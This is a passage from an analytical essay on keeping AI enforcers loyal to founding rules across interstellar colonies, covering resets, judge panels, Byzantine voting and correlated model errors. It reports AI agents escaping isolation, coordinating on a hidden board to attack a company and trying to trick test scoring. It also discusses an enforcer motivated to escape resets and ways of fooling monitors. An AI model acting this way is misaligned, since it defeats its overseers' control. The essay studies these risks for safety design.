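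Restoring only the instructions may not be enough either. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced an agent's goal with the opposite one after 15 quarters but left its record in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A colony would therefore have to clear the enforcer's record as well, or have an unaffected copy check the notes before passing them on.

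### Judges that start from the original state

For new or high-stakes decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting an AI judge from its original state and telling it only what it needs to know. To rule on the film, the judge would need to know how it grows, what it does to radiators and how to dissolve it, but not nine centuries of colonial politics, so it could not have grown sympathetic to the people who want the film.

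This removes drift caused by irrelevant experience, but it takes time and sacrifices expertise. A judge that has just taken a short course in a new science will miss things an experienced engineer would notice. A fresh start also does not protect the judge from the facts it needs. If it cannot understand the film without new physics, it faces the same ontological crisis as the enforcer it replaced.

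A fresh judge also depends on whoever writes its briefing. In Chen's tests, agents never broke a rule while they could see it in full, but they broke it in 30 per cent of trials on average after a summary replaced the older part of the record. A separate test, which gave agents summaries by other models as well as their own, suggested that the summariser mattered more than the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of trials when it used its own summary and in 53 per cent when it used DeepSeek-V4's, though each pairing had only 15 trials. Chen reduced violations to zero by keeping the rule outside the summary and adding it back afterwards, which used about 47 tokens. A colony could give each judge the founders' rule word for word from protected storage, but the briefing could still leave out an important fact about the film.

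To guard against a slanted briefing, the colony could start several judges and give them different summaries, with the evidence in different orders. Finnveden and colleagues would let some judges advise on what the others should hear, then have them all discuss the case. This would expose decisions that depend on the order of the arguments, but the judges could try only a few of the more than 3.6 million possible orders for ten arguments. It cannot help when every briefing omits the same fact. The process also uses more computing power, and the judges may not agree, so the colony needs a quorum rule. Finnveden and colleagues expect the process to remove much of the arbitrariness, but perhaps not all of it.

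### Supervision and repeated testing

Some work needs long experience, and an AI engineer that has studied the film for thirty years would be of little use if it started afresh every morning. Finnveden and colleagues would have such an AI supervised by copies of itself that know much less about the subject and must approve every new insight or design. The supervisors could stop anything catastrophic, even though they could not judge whether each step was wise. Other AIs could search for accurate summaries of the engineer's plans that would make the supervisors object.

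A supervisor that reads the engineer's reasoning may fall for the same bad argument. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading an AI's internal computations could reveal a change of goals without showing the supervisor what caused it.

Supervisors who know little will block some good ideas because they do not understand them. They may also approve a harmful plan if each step looks innocent. An engineer could ask for a thinner film, then for one that travels further, then for one that tolerates warm surfaces, and never mention a weapon. In a distant colony the supervisors would have to be local, whether they applied the founders' rule directly or followed rulings from a central interpreter.

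The colony would also keep testing its AIs as they learn. If all of them had to know about the film, a few copies could study it first, and the others would wait until testers had checked that the copies' goals had not changed. The same material might corrupt some of the testers, but Finnveden and colleagues answer that a few unaffected testers would be enough to raise the alarm, and that the colony could then reset both the testers and the AI they were testing. It could start with cheap tests and run expensive ones only when it suspected a problem.

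Regular tests are good at finding gradual change, such as the slow decline in the models that trained themselves. They are worse at catching sudden failure, because an enforcer might break down the day after it passes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of failure from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns show no clear connection with how full the agent's working memory is, so testers could not use a nearly full memory as a warning.

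### Refusing to consider an idea

Some arguments might defeat every check, for example by leaving all the judges that studied them in permanent disagreement. Finnveden and colleagues say that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to go any further. If it had to decide, it could choose an inferior but safe option, such as banning the film. It could also build simple AIs to recognise such an argument and keep it away from other AIs. A more cautious institution could stop all philosophical inquiry, and the most cautious could stop technological progress too, so that no case arose that the founders had not considered.

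A reader of their work doubted that such a filter could catch every bad argument. The reader imagined a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure, in which an AI discovers a way of arranging matter that supposedly doubles the output. The argument for it exploits a flaw in how all the civilisation's AIs reason, and the new arrangement produces something other than pleasure. A filter for philosophy might let this argument through because it looks like engineering. The reader also questioned whether a civilisation could stop philosophy and keep its technology, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. Finally, the reader thought that if the only workable method of lock-in lost 99 per cent of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility.

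One of the authors replied that an institution could be unreasonably conservative, with most of its AIs doing narrow jobs, a few developing technology, and none doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed a bad idea. The authors were arguing that lock-in is feasible, not that it is desirable. They accepted that nobody knows how reliably civilisations that choose to keep thinking would reach the right answers. Their best guess was that competent civilisations would mostly succeed, for instance by repeating their reasoning under different conditions and having many people and AIs review it.

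The film supports the reader's doubt about separating philosophy from technology, since whether the film is a weapon is partly a philosophical question. An enforcer that is not allowed to think about that question can only apply a default. The settlers lose many useful inventions if it forbids everything it cannot classify, but if it permits those things, the ban covers less and less as technology advances.

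Refusing to think also prevents moral correction. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can suppress changes an institution would welcome as well as those it wants to prevent. Suppose the founders defined mass killing as the death of many human beings, and the colony later included millions of conscious digital minds. If an AI enforcer began to protect those minds too, its supervisors might see this as drift and reset it.

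### The ethics of resetting a mind

Resetting a person to an earlier state would erase everything they had experienced since. Finnveden and colleagues have the same ethical worry about resets as about harsh tests, and they say an institution run this way might be a moral catastrophe if its AIs had interests that matter. A colony that reset one enforcer every day would perform about 365,000 resets in a thousand years, and it might switch off each fresh judge after a single case.

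They leave the question open but suggest that designers might be able to build AIs that such treatment does not hurt, since what harms a very different kind of mind may differ greatly from what harms a human. They also wanted to know whether unscrupulous people, whom ethical doubts would not stop, could build a stable institution.

Founders who took the danger seriously could save the enforcer's memories at each reset instead of deleting them. At 1.25 terabytes per copy, yearly resets would fill 1,250 terabytes in a thousand years, a small amount for a colony with its own chip factories. But being saved may be worth little to a mind that nobody runs again. The founders could instead design an enforcer that does not mind being reset. This would also make the colony safer, because an enforcer that came to value its memories would have a motive to escape the next reset.

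## How copies check and outvote one another

Seven fresh judges may look at the same factory and disagree about whether it makes weapons. The colony then has to turn their answers into one decision, even if some of the judges are broken or disloyal. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for aircraft and databases. Their methods do three jobs that are easy to confuse.

- Repair returns a damaged copy to the state in which the founders left it.
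- Agreement makes all loyal copies act on the same fact, or carry out orders in the same sequence, even if one member lies.
- Judgment decides whether an act breaks the rules.

Suppose a faulty scale at the factory shows 40 kilograms of uranium when there are only four. Repair preserves the false reading, and agreement ensures that every copy uses it. The judges then wrongly condemn the factory, even though their reasoning is sound.

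### The arithmetic of a majority

If each of the seven judges is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least four of them err. There are 35 ways to choose four judges out of seven. The chance that a particular four err while the other three are right is 0.01⁴ × 0.99³, or about 9.7 × 10⁻⁹, and 35 times this is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. Cases with five or more wrong judges add less than 1 per cent to the total. The panel therefore makes about one mistake in three million cases, compared with one in a hundred for a single judge. It would take nine such judges to meet the target of one miss in ten million, from Ord's illustrative numbers.

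This calculation assumes that the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Finnveden and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they propose majority votes among AIs with slightly different backgrounds. They claim only that such votes can remove drift that is effectively random.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose between two options, and each is independently right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. But in a confusing kind of case, where each judge is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a panel of seven independent judges is wrong 71 per cent of the time. Keeping judges apart does not make their errors independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that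 voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods.

### When a member lies

A broken or disloyal copy can do more harm than casting one wrong vote. It might tell half the group that the factory is a weapons plant and the other half that it is harmless. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a member may do anything. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (Wu, Yue and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a 1970s NASA project to build an ultra-reliable computer for aircraft control.

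The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city who communicate by messenger. They have to agree whether to attack, though some of them may be traitors. When a commander sends an order, a solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the one he sent.

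If one of three copies is a traitor, the group cannot guarantee that the honest copies will act alike and follow an honest report. Suppose enforcer copy A inspects the factory and reports to copies B and C, which then compare what they heard. A told B "weapon", but C says A told it "harmless". B cannot tell whether C is lying or A gave them different reports. B must follow A's report if A is honest, so it has to follow that report in both cases. By the same reasoning, C must follow whatever A told it. If A is the traitor, B therefore acts against the factory while C leaves it alone.

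Adding a fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what they heard from A, and each goes with the majority of its three reports. If D is the traitor, B still has two true reports, from A and C, and only one false one. The table shows what happens if A is the traitor.

| Copy | Heard from A | Heard from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | weapon | weapon, harmless | weapon |
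| C | weapon | weapon, harmless | weapon |
| D | harmless | weapon, weapon | weapon |

The three loyal copies agree, although A may have fooled them all about the factory.

In general, agreement without signatures needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to a group of three, which cannot tolerate even one traitor. If six members could tolerate two traitors, three computers could each simulate two of the six. One traitorous computer would then control only two simulated members, so the three computers could tolerate it. That contradicts the result for three, so tolerating two traitors takes at least seven members.

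Digital signatures make lying harder. A copy computes its signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only a holder of the key can produce it, so C can no longer invent a report from A. If A signs "weapon" for B and "harmless" for C, B and C compare messages, find A's signature on both and know that A is a traitor. They then apply a default the founders chose in advance. With signatures, three members are enough to cope with one traitor.

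However, this works only if the members know how long to wait for a message. Settlers who jam the colony's communications can make a loyal copy look silent. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that when nobody knows a firm limit on the delay, a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, even if messages are signed. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why. A group of seven with two traitors must be able to act on five answers, because the traitors may never reply. But the two missing answers may belong to loyal copies with jammed links, and then two of the five answers come from traitors. The three loyal copies still outnumber them. With six members, the group would have to act on four answers, and two loyal copies could not outvote two traitors.

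The method is practical on Earth. Castro and Liskov used it to build a file system that ran only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one. An attacker who delays messages can stall a vote but cannot make the loyal copies contradict one another. The delay may give settlers enough time to finish a weapon, so the founders would have to decide whether suspicious work must stop until the vote is complete.

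### Why the voting group has to be in the colony

Any method guaranteed to tolerate f traitors may need chains of f + 1 consecutive messages. On one planet this takes almost no time. In *Chasing the Speed of Light*, Berger, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) spread tens of computers across several continents, and the computers reached final decisions in less than 0.4 seconds. If the members were divided between the Sun and Proxima Centauri, three messages in a row would take almost 13 years.

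Giving only a few seats to distant copies would not help either. If five of the seven members were in the colony and two were around another star, the five could still reach a quorum of five. But the distant members would count as silent in every urgent case, which would use up the group's whole tolerance for faults. A single broken computer in the colony would then stop all decisions.

Light speed also rules out the arrangement that Finnveden and colleagues would otherwise prefer for a complex goal. In their scheme, central interpreters work hard to determine what the goal requires, and all other AIs ask them about unclear cases, which the interpreters could settle once for everybody. Several interpreters could share this role to avoid a single point of failure, and they would resolve their differences before anyone used a ruling. Between stars, the answer would come years too late, so every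 colony needs its own interpreters, and two colonies may decide the same question differently.

Distant copies can still check what a colony has done. *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping* (2025) describes a similar division of work between Earth and Mars. According to the paper, the signal delay of 3 to 22 minutes makes it impractical for both planets to add to the shared ledger in sync, but each can handle local payments and verify the other's records later.

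### From an alarm to a signed record

A colony with seven enforcer computers at separate sites might handle a suspicious factory like this:

1. Several sensors, or an inspecting copy, raise an alarm.
2. The seven members exchange signed messages until all the loyal ones hold the same evidence.
3. Each member starts a fresh judge from the founders' original copy, with its own summary of that evidence.
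4. The judges vote before they talk to one another, because discussion could spread one judge's mistake to the rest. They may then discuss the case and vote again.
5. The members exchange the signed votes until all the loyal ones hold the same list, and each applies the same counting rule to it.
6. The machines at the factory act when they receive the same signed verdict from three members. At most two members are traitors, so at least one of the three is loyal.
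7. The members send the evidence, summaries, votes and signatures to other colonies. They number each record so that nobody can pass off an old verdict as a new one.

In step 5, the founders have to decide how many votes are enough to stop the factory. The table gives the error rates for judges who are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, first with seven honest judges and then with two saboteurs who always vote for the wrong answer.

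| Votes needed | Weapon missed, all honest | Weapon missed, two saboteurs | False alarm, all honest | False alarm, two saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Two saboteurs make a simple majority vote almost 3,000 times less reliable, even when the loyal members agree on every verdict. The founders could require three votes to halt a factory temporarily and five to destroy it. A halt that might itself kill people, such as shutting down a power plant, would need more than three votes.

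When the record reaches another star, the copies there can check the signatures and run the same judges on the same summaries. A different verdict would point to faulty hardware or a forged vote. The auditors can also write new summaries to see whether the originals slanted the case. If a colony sends different versions of a record to two neighbours, the neighbours can expose the colony by comparing signatures, just as B and C exposed A. A gap in the numbering or a sudden silence is also a warning.

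An audit's result would arrive too late to stop a weapon that the judges had missed, but it could correct how the colony decides later cases and warn other colonies.

### How the vote can fail

Adding more judges cannot make up for misleading evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) consider a jury misled by an innocent person's hair, which the wind blew to the crime scene. If the first ten jurors wrongly vote to convict, the eleventh will probably do the same. In their model, a larger jury gets closer to the best possible reading of the evidence, so its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If a colony's evidence is misleading in one case in a thousand, even a million judges will be wrong in about one case in a thousand. Copies of one mind are also likely to misread the same evidence in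 the same way.

Settlers could hide a weapon from the judges by forging sensor data. Lamport and colleagues warn that their method only makes every processor use the same input, and they recommend several separate input devices for anything important. If a colony uses the median of three readings, one false reading cannot push the result outside the range of the two true ones, so the settlers have to forge two. This may be easy if the factory's owner installed all three sensors. The enforcer would do better to install its own sensors and measure different things, such as radiation, heat and the weight of deliveries.

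Capturing hardware can also defeat signatures, because a valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key, and whoever seizes a member's computer may be able to use its key. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently, and say that for this to hold under attack, members should run different software and have different passwords and administrators. An enforcer regime runs the same mind everywhere, which goes against part of this advice, but it can still give members separate buildings, power supplies and keys. If three of the seven computers were in one building, a single raid could defeat a group designed to survive two losses.

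A group of seven that needs five signatures for a verdict can't reach one after three members are destroyed. Three traitors are worse because they can get contradictory verdicts approved. If they tell two of the loyal members that the verdict is "halt" and the other two that it is "continue", and sign both, each verdict gets five signatures.

Regular restoration makes this much less likely. Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, showed how a group can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of its members become faulty within the same short window. Nobody has to know which member is faulty, because the system restores all of them in turn. Suppose each of seven members has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of becoming corrupt each day. If the colony restores them all once a year, three or more will be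 corrupt at the end of about one year in every 700. With daily restoration, the chance of this happening even once in 10,000 years is about one in 8,000. But restoration does not help if the settlers can capture three members within a day.

### Questions with too many answers

Once the judges have found that the factory is making a weapon, the colony has to decide how to respond. It could dismantle the machines, seal the site or replace the managers, and each of these could be done in many ways. Seven judges may propose seven different plans, leaving none with a majority. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct.

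For questions like this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that one or a few AIs propose plans and a majority approves or rejects them. The majority only needs to believe that a plan is safe, not that it is the best one. This turns an open question into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether sealing the site would leave anyone able to finish the weapon. Votes on new rules need more than this, because they concern every colony.

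The proposer still has a lot of power. A disloyal one could offer only safe plans that spare its allies, or keep offering bad ones until the settlers finished the weapon. Castro and Liskov's system has a similar weakness because one member proposes the order in which the group handles requests, but the others move on to the next member if that one appears to have failed. A colony could likewise give each proposer a deadline and then pass the task to another. It could also ask several members for plans at the start, so that no single disloyal proposer could keep a better plan from the voters. But voters who know less than the proposer may still miss a trap in a complicated plan.

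## Flaws that every copy shares

A panel of seven judges whose errors are independent makes about one mistake in three million cases. But all seven judges descend from the founding copy and inherit any flaw in it. For example, if that copy learned about self-replicating weapons only from examples made of metal, every judge may classify a weapon grown from living cells as a kind of farm, and the panel would then approve it unanimously with seven valid signatures.

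If a shared flaw makes all the judges fail together in 0.1 per cent of cases, the error rate stays near 0.1 per cent however many of them vote. The table assumes that each judge also errs independently in 1 per cent of the other cases.

| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |
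| 101 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

Going from one judge to three removes most of the errors, but adding more has almost no effect. Nine independent judges would meet the target of one miss in ten million, while nine judges that share this flaw would miss 10,000 times as many weapons. Better sensors would not help, because the judges have the right facts and misread them.

The figure of 0.1 per cent is also right only if cases arrive at random. Settlers who want a weapon would look for the one kind of case in a thousand that the enforcer misjudges, perhaps by experimenting on a stolen copy. They could then radio the trick to other colonies, where it would work equally well. An honest colony's warning would travel just as fast, but the others would still need a tested repair, and the whole regime can also fail through whoever is authorised to send repairs to every enforcer.

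### A thousand identical enforcers or a thousand different ones

Giving each colony a different enforcer is an obvious remedy for shared flaws, but it can make it more likely that at least one enforcer fails. Suppose there are 1,000 colonies, and each enforcer has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given century. If the enforcers fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If they are identical and always fail together, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

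| In one century | Independent enforcers | Identical enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all fail | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

Identical and independent enforcers have the same average number of failures, so the choice between them depends on how many colonies one failure ruins. If it ruins them all, identical enforcers are far safer. They would have a 99 per cent chance of getting the colonies through ten centuries, compared with about one in 22,000 for independent ones. If a failure ruins only the colony where it happens, independent enforcers are safer, because the other 999 or so colonies could resettle the lost one. A failure of identical enforcers would ruin every colony at once and leave nobody to rebuild, and the chance of this reaches 63 per cent over 100,000 years.

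A failed enforcer does harm only if somebody takes advantage of the failure. Let f be the chance that an enforcer fails in a century, and c the chance that a colony without a working enforcer then starts a galaxy-wide catastrophe. With N colonies, the total risk is 1 − (1 − fc)ᴺ if the enforcers fail independently and f[1 − (1 − c)ᴺ] if they all fail together. In the next table, f is fixed at 0.1 per cent.

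| Colonies | Chance that an unrestrained colony starts a catastrophe | Total risk, independent | Total risk, identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | certain | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 100 billion | one in a million | practically certain | 0.1% |

The choice between identical and independent enforcers hardly matters for 1,000 mostly peaceful colonies. Across a whole galaxy, identical enforcers keep the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, whereas independent ones would make catastrophe almost inevitable.

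Stone remarked that star systems all running one program would behave much alike, which pushes the total probability of a galaxy-wide catastrophe towards zero or one. Either the founding copy has a flaw that some colony will eventually run into, or it does not. The founders cannot be sure, but if they put the chance of such a flaw at 1 per cent, it can add at most 1 percentage point to the risk for the whole galaxy, just as the risk from vacuum decay has a ceiling. If they instead built 1,000 unrelated designs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance of launching at least one flawed enforcer would be 99.996 per cent.

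Stone also saw that a single harmful idea, or a virus in shared infrastructure, could cripple a civilisation whose parts are all alike. He suspected that the safest arrangement lies somewhere between uniformity and divergence, and that people would have to keep revising it as they learned more physics.

### Programs written apart that failed together

These calculations assume that the founders can choose independence. Engineers have tried to achieve it in software since 1978, when N-version programming was first proposed, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In this method, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer takes the majority output, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes.

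Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

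Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities, so the distance between the teams had not prevented shared faults.

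More than one student forgot that the angle between three points on a straight line can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same error. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

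Defenders of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The researchers had already been cautious in the original paper. The result covered only one problem, the programs ran to at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. The researchers concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts, so it could still be useful.

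Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI agents from the same specification. They varied the agent systems, models and programming languages. The programs again shared many failures, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 for a single program to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to less than one.

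Founders could not rule out such shared failures by testing alone. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. If two judges each fail in one case in 10,000, independence implies that they fail together in one case in 100 million. To confirm a joint failure rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure. By then they would have tested the pair directly as a single system, so they would not need to assume independence.

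### Shared mistakes among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of multiple-choice answers to test whether language models from different companies make independent errors. In one, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other collection, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

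Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Founders who bought two enforcers from different suppliers might unknowingly get models that share many errors.

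To see what correlation does to a panel, researchers estimate how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together, the effective number is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

As the number of judges, k, grows, the equivalent number of independent judges, n, approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.39, even a million judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

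In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured that correlation for nine models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlation.

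Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
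|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Open models tested by Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Copies with exactly the same errors | any number | 1 | 1 |

The effective number measures information and does not predict how often a majority will be right, but direct tests of voting are also discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best jury of three small models beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. When the models debated instead of voting, they did worse than their strongest member alone, so a colony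 should not expect its judges to correct a shared mistake by discussing it.

Some of the measured correlation may be an artefact. If an answer key is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and all be marked wrong. People also often disagree about the sentences Kohli used, although differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the lost accuracy. These models learned from similar text by similar methods, so they are weak evidence about deliberately different designs. They are better evidence against treating models from unrelated makers as independent checks.

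### When agents join one another

Agents can also fail together by persuading and helping one another. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages, and a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and an outside colleague, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

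When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". If a colony had drawn seven judges at random from those 533 agents, the chance that at least five had taken part in the attack would have been about 97 per cent. Five judges are enough for even the strictest quorum in the earlier example.

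Most of the agents' activity came from one internal model. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent (Greenblatt 2026). The incident therefore suggests that copies of one model, if they can communicate, may recruit one another into breaking a rule instead of reporting the breach. Colonies would have reason to restrict what their enforcers can say to each other and to have at least one differently built system monitor them.

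These findings are much weaker evidence about an enforcer that founders had spent a century testing. Nobody had assigned these agents to police one another, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents had all found and used the board, so they were not a random sample of those in the test. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable.

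At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take any part. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it. A lone objector always loses a majority vote, but it could still prevent a disaster if any member of the group can raise an alarm that outsiders hear.

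### What diversity costs

The easiest way to make judges differ is to give them different information, as with the varied briefings described earlier. This catches mistakes that depend on how the case was presented. Finnveden and colleagues compare this kind of redundancy to the rule in some armed forces that two operators must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. But if the founding copy classes every living weapon as a farm, the other copies will make the same mistake however the evidence is presented.

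Using different hardware protects against a bad batch of chips or a hidden circuit from one factory. But the enforcer then has to guard several factories, and comparing outputs becomes harder, because two working machines that do the same arithmetic in a different order may round differently. In a forerunner of Knight and Leveson's experiment, these rounding differences made correct programs look faulty. Knight and Leveson solved the problem by giving all their students the same function for comparing numbers, but that function was one more part that every program shared.

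The founders could also train the same design several times from different random starting points. Hossain and colleagues tried a small version of this, and the second training run added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five weaker judges to six of the strongest raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on one set of questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while the three models from competing companies were right 93.3 per cent of the time. On another set, about safety, the mixed panel did best. Weak judges add independent information but also mistakes, and clever settlers may find them easier to fool.

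Designs that share no architecture, training data or makers offer the best hope of avoiding shared flaws, but they cost the most. Shape of Code notes that N separate programs cost about N times as much as one, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds that this cost helped to confine N-version programming to a few fields that need very high reliability. AI has made extra programs cheap to write, but an extra enforcer would still be expensive to align because the founders would have to test and understand every design as thoroughly as if it were the only one.

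Different designs may also interpret the rules differently. One might permit the self-assembling mirror film because of its purpose while another forbids it because it could kill, though neither has malfunctioned. Finnveden and colleagues warn that AIs holding the institution's values separately could acquire slightly different versions of them and come into conflict, perhaps causing bigger problems than the original ambiguity.

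Before launch, the founders could run several designs on the same simulated cases, study every case on which they differ, and clarify the rule. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 per cent of questions. By comparing the models' answers, a human checker could have found every question that some got right and others got wrong. After launch, a disagreement can trigger a safe default. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. A colony could likewise halt a suspicious project when its designs disagreed, as long as the halt endangered nobody, but every extra design would bring its own false alarms.

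The founders could also build diversity into each colony by sending the same three enforcer designs to every colony and letting the majority decide. If each design had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that two or more were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent, and even then the majority would fail only where the flaws overlapped. Correlated errors would bring the risk back up towards 1 per cent, but the risk of a failure somewhere would not grow with the number of colonies, as it would if each colony had its own design. Distant auditors could also rerun a colony's decisions, because they would have the same three designs.

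Under this arrangement, two designs might outvote the third on the same question for five hundred years. If the third came to regard them as traitors to the founders, the colony would have an armed dispute among its enforcers. Such a dispute would be less dangerous if using any weapon required approval from more than one design, and if no design could build weapons of its own.

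## Changing the rules when messages take years

The founders will get some rules wrong, and a regime that lasts for thousands of years needs a way to correct those rules. Physicists may discover a route to vacuum decay that nobody had listed as a danger. An auditor may find that every enforcer mistakes living weapons for farms. People may also change their moral views, for example by deciding that a ban on mass killing should protect digital minds as well as humans.

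But an enforcer that accepts corrections can also accept sabotage. The same kind of signed message that can teach every enforcer that self-copying organisms may be weapons can also teach them that no organism ever is. Anyone who controls the amendments doesn't need to defeat the enforcers, because they will carry out the new rules.

Amendments also bring back the problem of succession. An AI that never ages needs no successor, but if a human government can amend the AI's rules, the regime depends on whoever leads that government in five thousand years. An attacker could also do harm by blocking amendments, since anyone who knows about a flaw can keep exploiting it if nobody can correct it.

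### Fifty years to tell everyone

Suppose the farthest colonies are 50 light-years from a centre that has the authority to issue amendments.

| Event | Years after the centre's first message |
|---|---|
| Every colony has received a change | 50 |
| The centre knows that every colony has received it | 100 |
| Every colony knows the result of a vote on a proposal | 150 |

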